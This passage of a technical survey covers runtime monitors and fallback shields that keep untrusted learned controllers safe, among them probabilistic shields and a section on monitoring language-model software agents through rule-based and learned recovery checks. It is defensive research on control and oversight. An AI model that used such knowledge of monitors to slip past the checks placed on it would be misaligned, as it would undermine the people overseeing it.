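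In their small example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the monitor starts with the range from −1 to 2. The untrusted controller tries to reach 4. The fallback is safe there, so the upper end of the range rises to 4. At 6, the fallback would let x climb past 8, so this state is recoverable only with a patch that commands "down" twice. A further patch extends the range to 8.

On the racing circuits, most extensions came in the first lap, and the number later settled at about 40 per lap. The program tests a small region around each new state instead of a single point. A larger region covers more states at once but is harder to prove safe. Over 15,000 decisions, the smallest regions led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions by the fallback, while the largest led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

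An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, and an extension took up to a second. If a car cannot wait that long, it can use the fallback at first and then use the finished proof on the next lap.

A larger recoverable region R does not prevent repeated switching between the fallback and the untrusted controller. In a test with two connected water tanks, one untrusted controller always commanded a high inflow. R soon stopped growing, and after that the fallback kept closing the valve and the controller kept reopening it, with both tanks nearly full.

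### Fallbacks that also serve the task

*Dynamic model predictive shielding* is the method in which Banerjee and colleagues put a planner in front of the plain fallback to reduce recovery regret, the reward lost when the fallback acts. After a rejection the planner looks for actions a₀, …, a_n that

maximise r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_(n−1) + γⁿQ(s_n, a_n),

subject to every state on the way being recoverable for the plain fallback. Here r_i is the reward at step i, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Q is the learned policy's own estimate of the reward still to come. The system executes only the first action and then checks again.

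The safety proof does not depend on the planner's choices or on Q, so engineers do not need to trust either. In the train example with two actions, planning brings no benefit because braking is the only alternative to a rejected acceleration.

In the hardest tests, the goal lay behind two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. The plain fallback pushed the agent back out whenever it tried to pass through. As training went on, the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so in many cases the fallback intervened more often. With the planner, the agent learned to get through both openings. In one version of this task, the average final reward was 13.0 with the planner and −0.9 without it.

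For the eight tasks with moving obstacles, Banerjee and colleagues give an average of 24.7 interventions per episode with the planner and 124.1 without it. Their individual results average about 21 and 90, which fits the 76 per cent reduction they report elsewhere in the paper. The planner's advantage is large either way, but it varies by task. In one task with a two-wheeled robot, interventions fell only from 145 to 105 per episode.

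They also prove that the recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planner considers more samples. With a typical γ of 0.99 and their horizon of n = 5 steps, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the theorem guarantees little at this horizon and the good results must come mainly from the estimate Q. Planning took 0.4 seconds per decision in unoptimised code. The method assumes a perfect model and no disturbances.

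*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, November 2025) describes a shield that intervenes earlier. It checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next N steps, and replans if it would not. The agent works on a grid and keeps a table of how good each action is in each cell. To replan, the shield copies the part of the table that covers nearby cells and updates the copy by simulating many moves there, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one as it would in reality. The agent then picks its next action from the updated copy. The original table does not change, so the agent can return to its old route when an obstacle disappears.

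The agent trained in one grid and was tested in a slightly different one. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the route it had learned. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the number of steps each method needed divided by the fewest possible, averaged over several starting cells.

| Response to an unsafe proposal | Blocked route | Closed gate | Computing time per step |
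|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | never arrives | 1.00 | 0.75 s (gate) |
| Replan, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.07 | 0.86 s (gate) |
| Replan, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 s and 0.94 s |
| Replan, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.76 s and 0.97 s |

Stopping did best at the gate because waiting there was the fastest solution. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been better. With N = 0, the agent got caught in a loop in front of the new obstacles. A small share of random but safe moves helps it escape such loops, but these moves also account for most of the remaining detours. The grids had at most 49 cells, and Jin and colleagues claim optimal behaviour only where the obstacles do not move.

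### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is the best-documented fallback in regular service. Its untrusted policy is the pilot. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system locates the aircraft by GPS and scans a digital map of the terrain around its present and projected position. It starts the recovery at the last moment when the aircraft can still avoid the ground.

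The system starts late by design, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and repeatedly pulling them up would itself be dangerous. The developers therefore ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. This is almost the reverse of the safety theorem's priorities, which allow any number of unnecessary interventions but no collision. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes. According to Asia Times, the system returns control at a safe altitude. It does not land the aircraft, so if the pilot never regained consciousness, the aircraft would still crash when it ran out of fuel.

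Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 flights in the test programme, which ended in 2010. If real emergencies resembled the tests, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one recovery in about 550 would fail. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system.

AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count available, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. For comparison, DefenceTalk quotes figures of 34 crashes and 24 deaths from US Air Force F-16s flying into the ground between 1992 and 2004. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal accidents of this kind. The saves are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but they can't confirm that percentage without a count of the aircraft with the system that hit the ground anyway. Other air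 forces are still adopting the system. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December.

### Software agents as the hard case

A software agent built on a language model reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools that edit files, run commands, buy things or send messages. Placing a monitor between the agent and its tools is easy because every action already passes through a program, but finding a fallback is much harder.

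One reason is that many of the agent's actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. Most messages do no harm, but if one reveals a password, the fallback cannot make the recipient forget it. The train's monitor can let the driver come close to the limit because the brakes are still available, whereas a monitor for messages has to classify the content correctly before the agent sends it.

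Refusing is not always safe either. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight and must hold a valid ticket at all times. If the agent cancels the old ticket first and a monitor then blocks the purchase of the new one, the traveller has no ticket. Doing nothing more is a valid fallback before the cancellation but not after it. A monitor that applied the acceptance test would block the cancellation and let the agent buy a refundable ticket first. The fallback would then be to return the new ticket while a refund is still possible, so the state must include the time left for a refund.

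The test also needs a model of what an action does. For the train, a formula is enough, but the effect of a command or an email depends on other programs and people. A learned model could predict these effects, but *Towards Safe World Models* warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that searches for a plan the monitor will accept may therefore find one that the monitor accepts in error.

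*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces written rules instead of relying on prediction. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule can make the agent ask the user before running a command that deletes files outside its working folder. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action instead, or have the language model re-examine its plan. In tests with agents that write and run code, the rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

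AgentSpec meets two of the safety proof's requirements, since it has a response available whenever a rule applies and its checks do not depend on how the agent reached its decision. It lacks sound testing and closure, because nobody has proved that every action the rules permit leaves the system recoverable, or that stopping the agent does. The rules resemble the guards in a verified controller but were not derived from a proof, so they protect only against the hazards that whoever wrote them foresaw.

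*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's safety as a sequential decision problem. Its monitor estimates whether the agent's current course will lead to harm, and replaces a risky action with one that leads away from the danger. Reinforcement learning in a simulator jointly trains the recovery policy and the safety estimate. In simulated driving and online commerce, the method kept language-model agents from crashing or going bankrupt while largely preserving their performance.

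This design has the right structure for the proof, because it tests what can still happen after the action and its fallback does more than refuse. But both the test and the fallback are learned, so soundness and closure are shown experimentally rather than proved. The design also needs a simulator for the agent's tasks, which is more realistic for driving than for office work.

Engineers can sometimes change the system so that a fallback exists. They can let the agent work on a copy of the files, keep deleted items for a month, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. If the agent works on a copy with no network connection, restoring the last snapshot is a fallback that works from every state of the files, provided the agent cannot touch the snapshot or the program that restores it. The untouched original serves as the terminal set. This fallback is no longer enough once the agent needs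 an answer from someone outside, because it must then send a real message, which restoring the snapshot cannot undo.

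## Recoverability with a stated probability

Every test so far has required the fallback to succeed against every disturbance in W. Engineers often describe wind, friction and sensor errors by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which makes large errors rare but rules none out. If the train's braking rate in each second is 2 m/s² plus a Gaussian error, then however far a moving train is from the limit, some sequence of errors would carry it past. No moving state is then recoverable, so the monitor never lets the train leave the station. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in classical shields, which block every action that could lead to a bad state with any positive probability.

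### Tolerating a small chance of failure

The usual remedy is to allow the recovery to fail with a small probability ε. The monitor then accepts an action a in state s if

P(s₁, …, s_τ ∈ S and s_τ ∈ T for some τ ≤ N) ≥ 1 − ε,

where a produces s₁ and the fallback chooses every later action. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, call a state *ε-recoverable* if this holds for the action that the learned policy would take there.

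Suppose the wet leaves from the earlier example, which halve the braking rate for the whole stop, lie on one approach in a thousand. The thresholds for accelerating at 10 m/s were 40.75 metres on clean rails and 71 metres with possible leaves. With ε = 0.01 the monitor can ignore the leaves and accept acceleration at 41 metres, but with ε = 0.0001 it requires 71 metres.

The tolerance ε applies only until the system reaches the terminal set T. The fallback must then keep the system there with certainty, so Bastani and colleagues assume that disturbances have a known upper bound. Without one, a large enough disturbance can push the system out of the safe set at any step. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, conclude that no guarantee over unlimited time is then possible. The train is an easier case because an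 error in the braking rate need not move it once it is parked.

### Risk per step and risk per run

A small risk at each step can still add up to a large one. Suppose a metro train makes the same approach over and over, and each time the monitor accepts an action that fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise brings the train back to the same state. With ε = 0.001, every one of these actions passes the test. But the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

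1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

After 5,000 steps it is above 99 per cent, and if the train runs forever, it is certain to fail eventually.

In the earlier induction, an accepted action always led to a recoverable state. Now each acceptance adds a chance that the recovery fails. A rejection adds nothing, because the fallback only carries on with a recovery whose risk the monitor already counted at the last acceptance. If the system starts in T and the monitor uses the tolerance ε_t at step t, then

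P(the run violates safety) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

This is a *union bound*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

A designer can therefore fix a risk budget ε for the whole run and divide it among the steps. For a run of 1,000 steps with a budget of 1 per cent, each step gets 0.00001. For a run with no fixed end, Bastani and colleagues use

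ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to ε over all steps. With a budget of 1 per cent, the first step gets 0.006 and the thousandth only 0.000000006, so the monitor grows stricter the longer it runs. The division is also wasteful, since a harmless action uses up its share of the budget just as a risky one does. To spend the budget only on actual risk, the monitor needs a model that gives the probability of each outcome.

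### Shields for Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If it has finitely many states, a program called a probabilistic model checker can compute q(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield from these numbers. It allows a if

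c · q(s, a) ≤ min over all actions a′ of q(s, a′),

where c is a factor between 0 and 1. With c = 1 only the safest actions pass, with c = 0 every action does, and with c = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed threshold would block them all. A relative threshold always leaves the safest action available. But if the safest action has a 40 per cent risk, c = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 80 per cent. If any action has no risk, the shield allows only actions without risk, which makes it as strict as a classical shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of threshold. Its shield requires a fixed probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action meets that requirement,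 it allows those close to the safest.

Jansen and colleagues kept the model small by leaving out everything that affects only the reward. The model includes each agent's position, whose turn it is, and the other agents' habits, estimated from observation, but not which rewards are still uncollected. In their experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse service robots, this made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model. The shielded learners had fewer accidents and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

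A shield of this kind still limits risk only step by step. Suppose the train passes two junctions. At each, the driver can go carefully, with a 3 per cent risk of an accident, or quickly, with a 6 per cent risk. With c = 0.5, the shield allows the driver to go quickly at both.

| First junction | Second junction | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 5.9% |
| quick | careful | 8.8% |
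| careful | quick | 8.8% |
| quick | quick | 11.6% |

If the risk over the whole run must not exceed 10 per cent, the quick option is acceptable at the second junction only if the agent passed the first carefully. A shield that uses only the current state cannot make that distinction. Heck and colleagues use a similar example to show that shields with relative thresholds do not guarantee any level of safety for the whole run.

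### Why the monitor needs to know the other branches

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for probabilistic safety, even one that remembers the past, can both guarantee the required level and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof uses a small example, which we can recast as a railway. A signal sends the train left or right with equal probability. On each branch, the driver can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes an accident, and the permitted risk is one half. A driver who chooses the dangerous action on only one branch meets the requirement, but one who chooses it on both is certain to crash. When the train goes left and the driver asks for the dangerous action, the shield cannot tell what the driver would have done on the right. It must therefore risk either blocking a driver who meets the requirement or allowing one who does not.

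Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about unobserved branches and allows risky actions only after enough safe ones. It guarantees the required safety level, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best about unobserved branches and blocks risky actions once the observed path has used up the risk budget. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which branch may take the risk, such as the left one. It is safe, and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues work toward such a shield by gradually permitting more actions after particular histories, but this can require a very large number of histories.

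Another solution is to make the policy divide the risk explicitly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ProbShield, a shield that does this for an MDP with known probabilities. The monitor stores the remaining risk budget as part of its state. With each action, the policy assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the probability-weighted average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

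For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is 0.02 from A and 0.5 from B. The action needs a budget of at least

0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.068,

so the monitor can accept it, and the policy can assign the remaining 0.032 to either branch. At the railway signal, the driver who is reckless only on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages one half. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the monitor there sees only the actions and gets no such declaration.

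### Testing recoveries by sampling

When the state is continuous, a monitor can estimate the probability of recovery by simulating the fallback many times with random disturbances. Li and Bastani's *robust model predictive shielding* draws a box around all the simulated states at each future moment. Together the boxes form a tube, and the monitor accepts the action if the whole tube is safe and the last box lies inside the terminal set. With n state variables, their theorem asks for a number of simulations M that satisfies

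M ≥ (n · ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is the chance that the real system leaves a given box because of random disturbances, and δ is the chance that the simulations were unrepresentative and the box is too small for the claim about ε to hold. More simulations can reduce δ but cannot remove the randomness that ε describes.

Their experiments used 1,500 simulations and systems with four state variables. For δ = 0.05, the formula then gives an ε of about 0.15 for each box, a weak guarantee. They also reused tubes computed from one starting state and estimated the terminal set by sampling, and they acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. The shielded systems nevertheless stayed safe in every test. In the hardest task, a vehicle among random obstacles, shielding reduced the share of runs that reached the goal by about 20 per cent.

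*Statistical model predictive shielding*, the 2021 method of Bastani and colleagues, does without the boxes. It simulates K complete recoveries and accepts the action only if all of them succeed. If the true chance of failure is at least ε, all K succeed with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^K. To keep this below δ, the monitor needs

K = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

simulations, rounded up. The table gives the resulting numbers for the pole-balancing task, along with the time that Bastani and colleagues report for each decision.

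| ε and δ | Simulated recoveries | Statistical shielding | Robust shielding with tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.0 s | 1,958 s |

Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the monitor's own samples, the shielded policy has a risk of at most ε over unlimited time. This requires the shrinking tolerances given earlier for both ε and δ, so the number of simulations per decision soon becomes prohibitive. With a total of 0.05 for each, the first decision takes 114 simulations and the thousandth about 570 million.

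Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant, which gives a guarantee only for each step. Their experiments used 59 simulations per decision. A 5 per cent risk per step would permit an accident in almost every run of 200 steps, yet none occurred in 100 test runs of each of the two main tasks. That result gives 95 per cent confidence, for each task, that the risk per run is below about 3 per cent. This is stronger evidence of safety than the guarantee provides, but it applies only to the tested tasks.

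### Randomness in the world and ignorance about it

These methods assume that the model gives the right probabilities. An error in the model can affect every system that relies on it, whereas independent random disturbances affect only some. Suppose 100 identical trains approach their limits. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of meeting wet leaves that its monitor ignored, about five will pass the limit. Now suppose there are no leaves, but a 5 per cent chance that the engineers overestimated the braking rate of this type of train. If their figure is right, no train passes the limit. If it is wrong, every train that relied on it may. More measurements, including estimates of the braking rate made while the train runs, can reduce the second risk but not the first.

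Bastani and colleagues extend their method to unknown dynamics by assuming a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. Their bound is a single number averaged over both the disturbances and the dynamics, so it applies to a robot drawn at random from that distribution. A particular robot may be much more dangerous than the average.

### February 2026: recovery with a learned Gaussian process

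Sampling is impractical at very low tolerances. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, a monitor needs about 46,000 simulations per decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the samples with a calculation. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, which is large where there is little data. The paper uses one for each state variable, trained to predict how that variable changes from step to step.

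The monitor uses the measured state and the proposed action to predict the mean and spread of the state at each later step of the fallback. It draws an ellipsoid of z standard deviations around each mean, and accepts the action if all the ellipsoids are safe and the last lies inside the terminal set. Lowering the tolerance increases z but not the computing time.

The safety theorem states that if the tolerances for the individual steps add up to ε, the run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability accounts for disturbances, sensor noise and the model's stated uncertainty. The result holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the learned model's errors are larger than its stated uncertainty allows. The theorem also assumes smooth dynamics, predictions that are close to Gaussian, and a linear fallback with a known terminal set, even though the dynamics are unknown.

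The value of z looks too small. Goodall takes it from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives z = 3.72 for a tolerance of 0.0001. The theorem requires the ellipsoids to contain all but 0.01 per cent of the distribution, but with four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.8 per cent.

In the experiments, the shielded policy was safe in every evaluation at the end of training on all ten tasks. The theoretical bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. On seven tasks, the policy earned the highest reward, or tied for it, among the methods that were always safe. Early in training, however, the models were poorly calibrated and violations occurred, so the guarantee starts only once the model has learned enough. On the largest system, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the terminal set was too small for the learned policy ever to act. The fallback took over at every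 step, and the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but made no progress.

### June 2026: robust shields for unknown probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend ProbShield's budget to MDPs whose transition probabilities are not known exactly. They try each action many times in a simulator and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. The monitor then uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals.

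In the earlier example, an action led to the dangerous state B with probability 0.1, and the budget was 0.1. Suppose this probability is an estimate, because B followed in 10 of 100 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. In the worst case, the action needs a budget of

0.824 · 0.02 + 0.176 · 0.5 ≈ 0.104,

so the robust monitor rejects it, although a monitor that trusted the estimate would accept it. If B followed in 100 of 1,000 trials, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.120 and the required budget to 0.078, so the robust monitor accepts.

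Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the safety requirement for all probabilities within the intervals, and that the shield always permits some way to continue. Under further conditions, the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The permitted risk p covers chance events during a run, while a separate confidence level, 95 per cent in the experiments, covers the possibility that some true probability lies outside its interval. If one does, the bound p no longer holds, and running the system more often does not help.

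The data cannot show that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent interval still allows a probability of up to 0.37 per cent. The experimenters therefore assume either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability.

They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 trials per state and action. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of trials was small or moderate. The robust shields met it but earned lower rewards, and their results approached those of a shield based on the true probabilities as the data grew. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes.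 A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has nearly an even chance of completing 15 without a failure, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

### October 2026: RECREG and rules with memory

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) apply the same idea to *regular safety properties*, rules whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. One such rule, from the game *Seaquest*, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. As in Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, the monitor also tracks the automaton's state, which indicates how many steps are left.

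RECREG also trains a second policy, the fallback, to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The monitor allows an action if this probability is below ε_t when the fallback acts afterwards. Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of the combined policy instead. How the monitor obtains the probability depends on the information available to it.

- In *exact* mode it knows the transition probabilities and computes the risk, so the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
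- In *model-based* mode it estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence once the system has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In *model-free* mode it learns the risk directly by trial and error, and the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

The required number of visits can be very large because it grows with (H/ε_t)², where H is the number of steps within which an action's danger must become apparent. For H = 10 and ε_t = 0.0001, this factor is ten billion. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that such an H exists, an assumption that serves the same purpose as the terminal set in earlier methods. They justify it with cases such as a submarine that runs out of oxygen within a known time if it does not surface.

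The main theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the fallback's risk from the start is below ε and the tolerances ε_t add up to no more than ε. The proof appears to leave out the risk the fallback takes before the monitor first accepts an action. Suppose ε is 0.01, the first two tolerances are 0.005 each, and every action at the start has a risk of 0.009. The monitor rejects the proposed action, and the fallback takes that risk. At the next step the monitor may accept an action with a risk of 0.0049, which brings the total to nearly 0.014. Adding the fallback's initial risk to the union bound limits the total risk to 2ε. The other recovery-based theorems avoid this problem because they assume the system starts in the terminal set, where the fallback has no risk.

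Goodall and Belardinelli find an equal division of the budget among the steps too cautious in practice. They instead subtract only the risk r that the current step itself carries, and set the budget for the rest of the run to

(ε_t − r) / (1 − r).

The budget is divided by 1 − r because it is needed only if the system survives this step. This uses less of the budget on harmless actions, but the union bound no longer applies, because every next state gets the same budget. Suppose an action has no immediate risk but leads with probability 0.08 to a state where even the fallback fails 10 per cent of the time. Its total risk of 0.008 fits a budget of 0.01. But on the other 92 per cent of runs the policy still has the whole 0.01 left, so the overall risk can reach about 0.017. ProbShield avoids this by dividing the budget among the possible next states.

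The table compares RECREG in exact mode with ProbShield on four tasks with known probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

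RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, since its policy must also divide a budget among all possible next states and is therefore harder to train. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by no more than the stated margin of error.

For *Seaquest*, where the input is the screen image, RECREG estimates the risk by simulating the game in a learned neural model. It scored higher than the other methods tested and rarely broke the rules. The guarantee here depends on the neural model's accuracy, which has no bound like the confidence intervals of the June shields.

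## When the model, the sensed state or the timing is wrong

The safety proof assumes that the model covers what the real system will do, that the monitor's estimate of the present state is correct, and that actions take effect on time. Logic cannot establish these assumptions because they concern brakes, sensors and computers, so engineers have to find out how large the error in each can be and design the test to tolerate it.

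### The margin each error requires

At 10 m/s with 41 metres left, the train's monitor accepts one second of acceleration, which leaves 30.5 metres at 11 m/s. Full braking then needs 30.25 metres, so the train has only 25 centimetres to spare.

If the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the train passes the limit at √(11² − 2 · 1.5 · 30.5), or about 5.4 m/s. If they deliver the full 2 m/s² but engage half a second late, the train first rolls another 5.5 metres and passes the limit at about 4.6 m/s. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the train passes the limit at about 2.6 m/s.

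To find the necessary margins, we can repeat the derivation of the test for the worst case. Suppose the brakes deliver at least b, take hold at most τ seconds late, and the distance reading d is at most e metres too high. The monitor may then accept acceleration only if

d − e − (v + ½) ≥ (v + 1)τ + (v + 1)²/(2b).

| Error | Extra distance required | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² | (v + 1)² · (1/(2b) − 1/4) | 10.1 m | 36.8 m |
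| Brakes take hold 0.5 s late | (v + 1)τ | 5.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Distance reads 2 m too high | e | 2 m | 2 m |

With all three errors, the threshold at 10 m/s rises from 40.75 to 58.3 metres. A fixed margin in metres covers the distance sensor's error, but weak brakes require a margin that grows with the square of the speed. An error in the measured speed also requires extra margin. If the speedometer shows 10 m/s when the train is travelling at 10.5 m/s, the train accepted at 41 metres passes the limit at 3.5 m/s, and preventing this takes another 3.3 metres.

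The margin for late brakes is based on the train rolling at constant speed until the brakes take hold. If the train keeps accelerating during that time, a half-second delay requires a margin of 8.4 metres instead of 5.5. Designers have to get such details from the real machine.

Margins also make a monitor reject safe actions. With all three margins, it rejects acceleration between 40.75 and 58.3 metres even when the brakes, the sensor and the timing are perfect. A system that learns about its own errors as it runs can avoid some of these rejections.

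### When observations contradict the model

Suppose the train brakes for one second and slows from 11 m/s to 9.5 m/s instead of the predicted 9 m/s. A ModelPlex model monitor detects the discrepancy, but someone still has to decide how the system should respond.

*Justified Speculative Control*, which Fulton and Platzer (2018) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, gives the learning agent more freedom in this situation. Each cycle has four steps:

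1. The model monitor checks whether the last state, the last action and the present state fit the verified model.
2. If they fit, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If they do not fit, the agent may choose any action at all.
4. The system executes the action, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the result.

The theorem applies when the model is accurate. If the system starts in a permitted state and every permitted action has an effect that the model allows, then every state the agent visits during learning is safe, whatever the learning algorithm. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to the finished policy, provided that a known safe fallback is available.

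They tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where even full braking would end in a crash. The results table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps. In the runs with position errors, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, an error the model did not account for.

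| Outcome | Monitored, accurate model | Plain Q-learning, accurate model | Monitored, position errors | Plain Q-learning, position errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Loses the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The monitor prevented the crashes, but from 96 per cent of the starting states the monitored car fell so far behind that it lost the other car. Plain Q-learning was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from more than four fifths of the starting states and had hardly improved since step 1,000.

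Fulton and Platzer attribute the five remaining crashes to the injected errors. These results are weak evidence on whether it is wise to permit any action after a violation. A single position error contradicts the model for one step, so the restrictions usually return at the next step. The experiment also doesn't test switching to a fallback instead. When the agent was rewarded for returning to states the model describes, the number of starts that ended in a crash fell from 18 to 16 with 25 per cent errors and from 41 to 34 with 50 per cent.

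The extra freedom exists because a refuted model no longer justifies its list of safe actions. A rule to brake, for example, may be wrong for a car that has begun to slide. For the train with weak brakes, however, the freedom can only do harm, because braking is still the best action and the driver is now free to accelerate.

A Simplex design switches to the fallback instead. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) examines when this is enough. If the controller proposes a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the brakes, and the invariant still holds. But a physical deviation has already happened by the time the sensors show it. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had acted at the start of the step that went wrong, which a real system cannot go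 back and do.

Engineers therefore add a bounded deviation to the model, so that when the controller commands u, the actual effect may be any value within Δ of u. They prove the invariant for all of these values, and the monitor checks whether at least one of them is consistent with the latest measurements. With a commanded braking rate of 2 m/s² and Δ = 0.5, the train that slowed from 11 to 9.5 m/s is within the bound, so the proof still covers it. If it had slowed only to 10 m/s, the monitor would apply the brakes as the best available response, but without a guarantee that the train would stop in time.

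### Keeping several models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) acknowledge that methods such as their earlier Justified Speculative Control give no formal guarantee once the model fails. They start instead with several models, each with a controller and a proof, and the agent can take only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the agent discards that model, and the remaining models may permit more actions.

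The train might start with three models, in which the brakes deliver 2, 1.5 or 1 m/s². Under the strictest model, a train moving at 10 m/s must be at least 71 metres from the limit to accelerate safely. If the train brakes for a second and slows by exactly 2 m/s, only the first model still fits, and the distance required at 10 m/s drops to 40.75 metres. One version of the algorithm is designed to prioritise actions that can rule out models, so it would try the brakes early, while the limit was still far away.

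The guarantee requires one of the initial models to be accurate and at least one action to be safe under every remaining model. It also depends on which conditions the models hold constant. A test on dry rails rules out weak brakes, but it does not rule out wet leaves further down the line unless every model holds rail conditions constant along the whole line.

### Tightening the bounds from measurements

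Feng and colleagues use one model with unknown quantities instead of a list of models, and use measurements to narrow the range of each quantity. In one of their train examples, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.3, brakes with a nominal rate of 2 m/s² are guaranteed to deliver at least 0.9 · 2 − 0.3 = 1.5 m/s². If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 1.8 m/s², and the stopping distance from 11 m/s falls from 40.3 to 33.6 metres.

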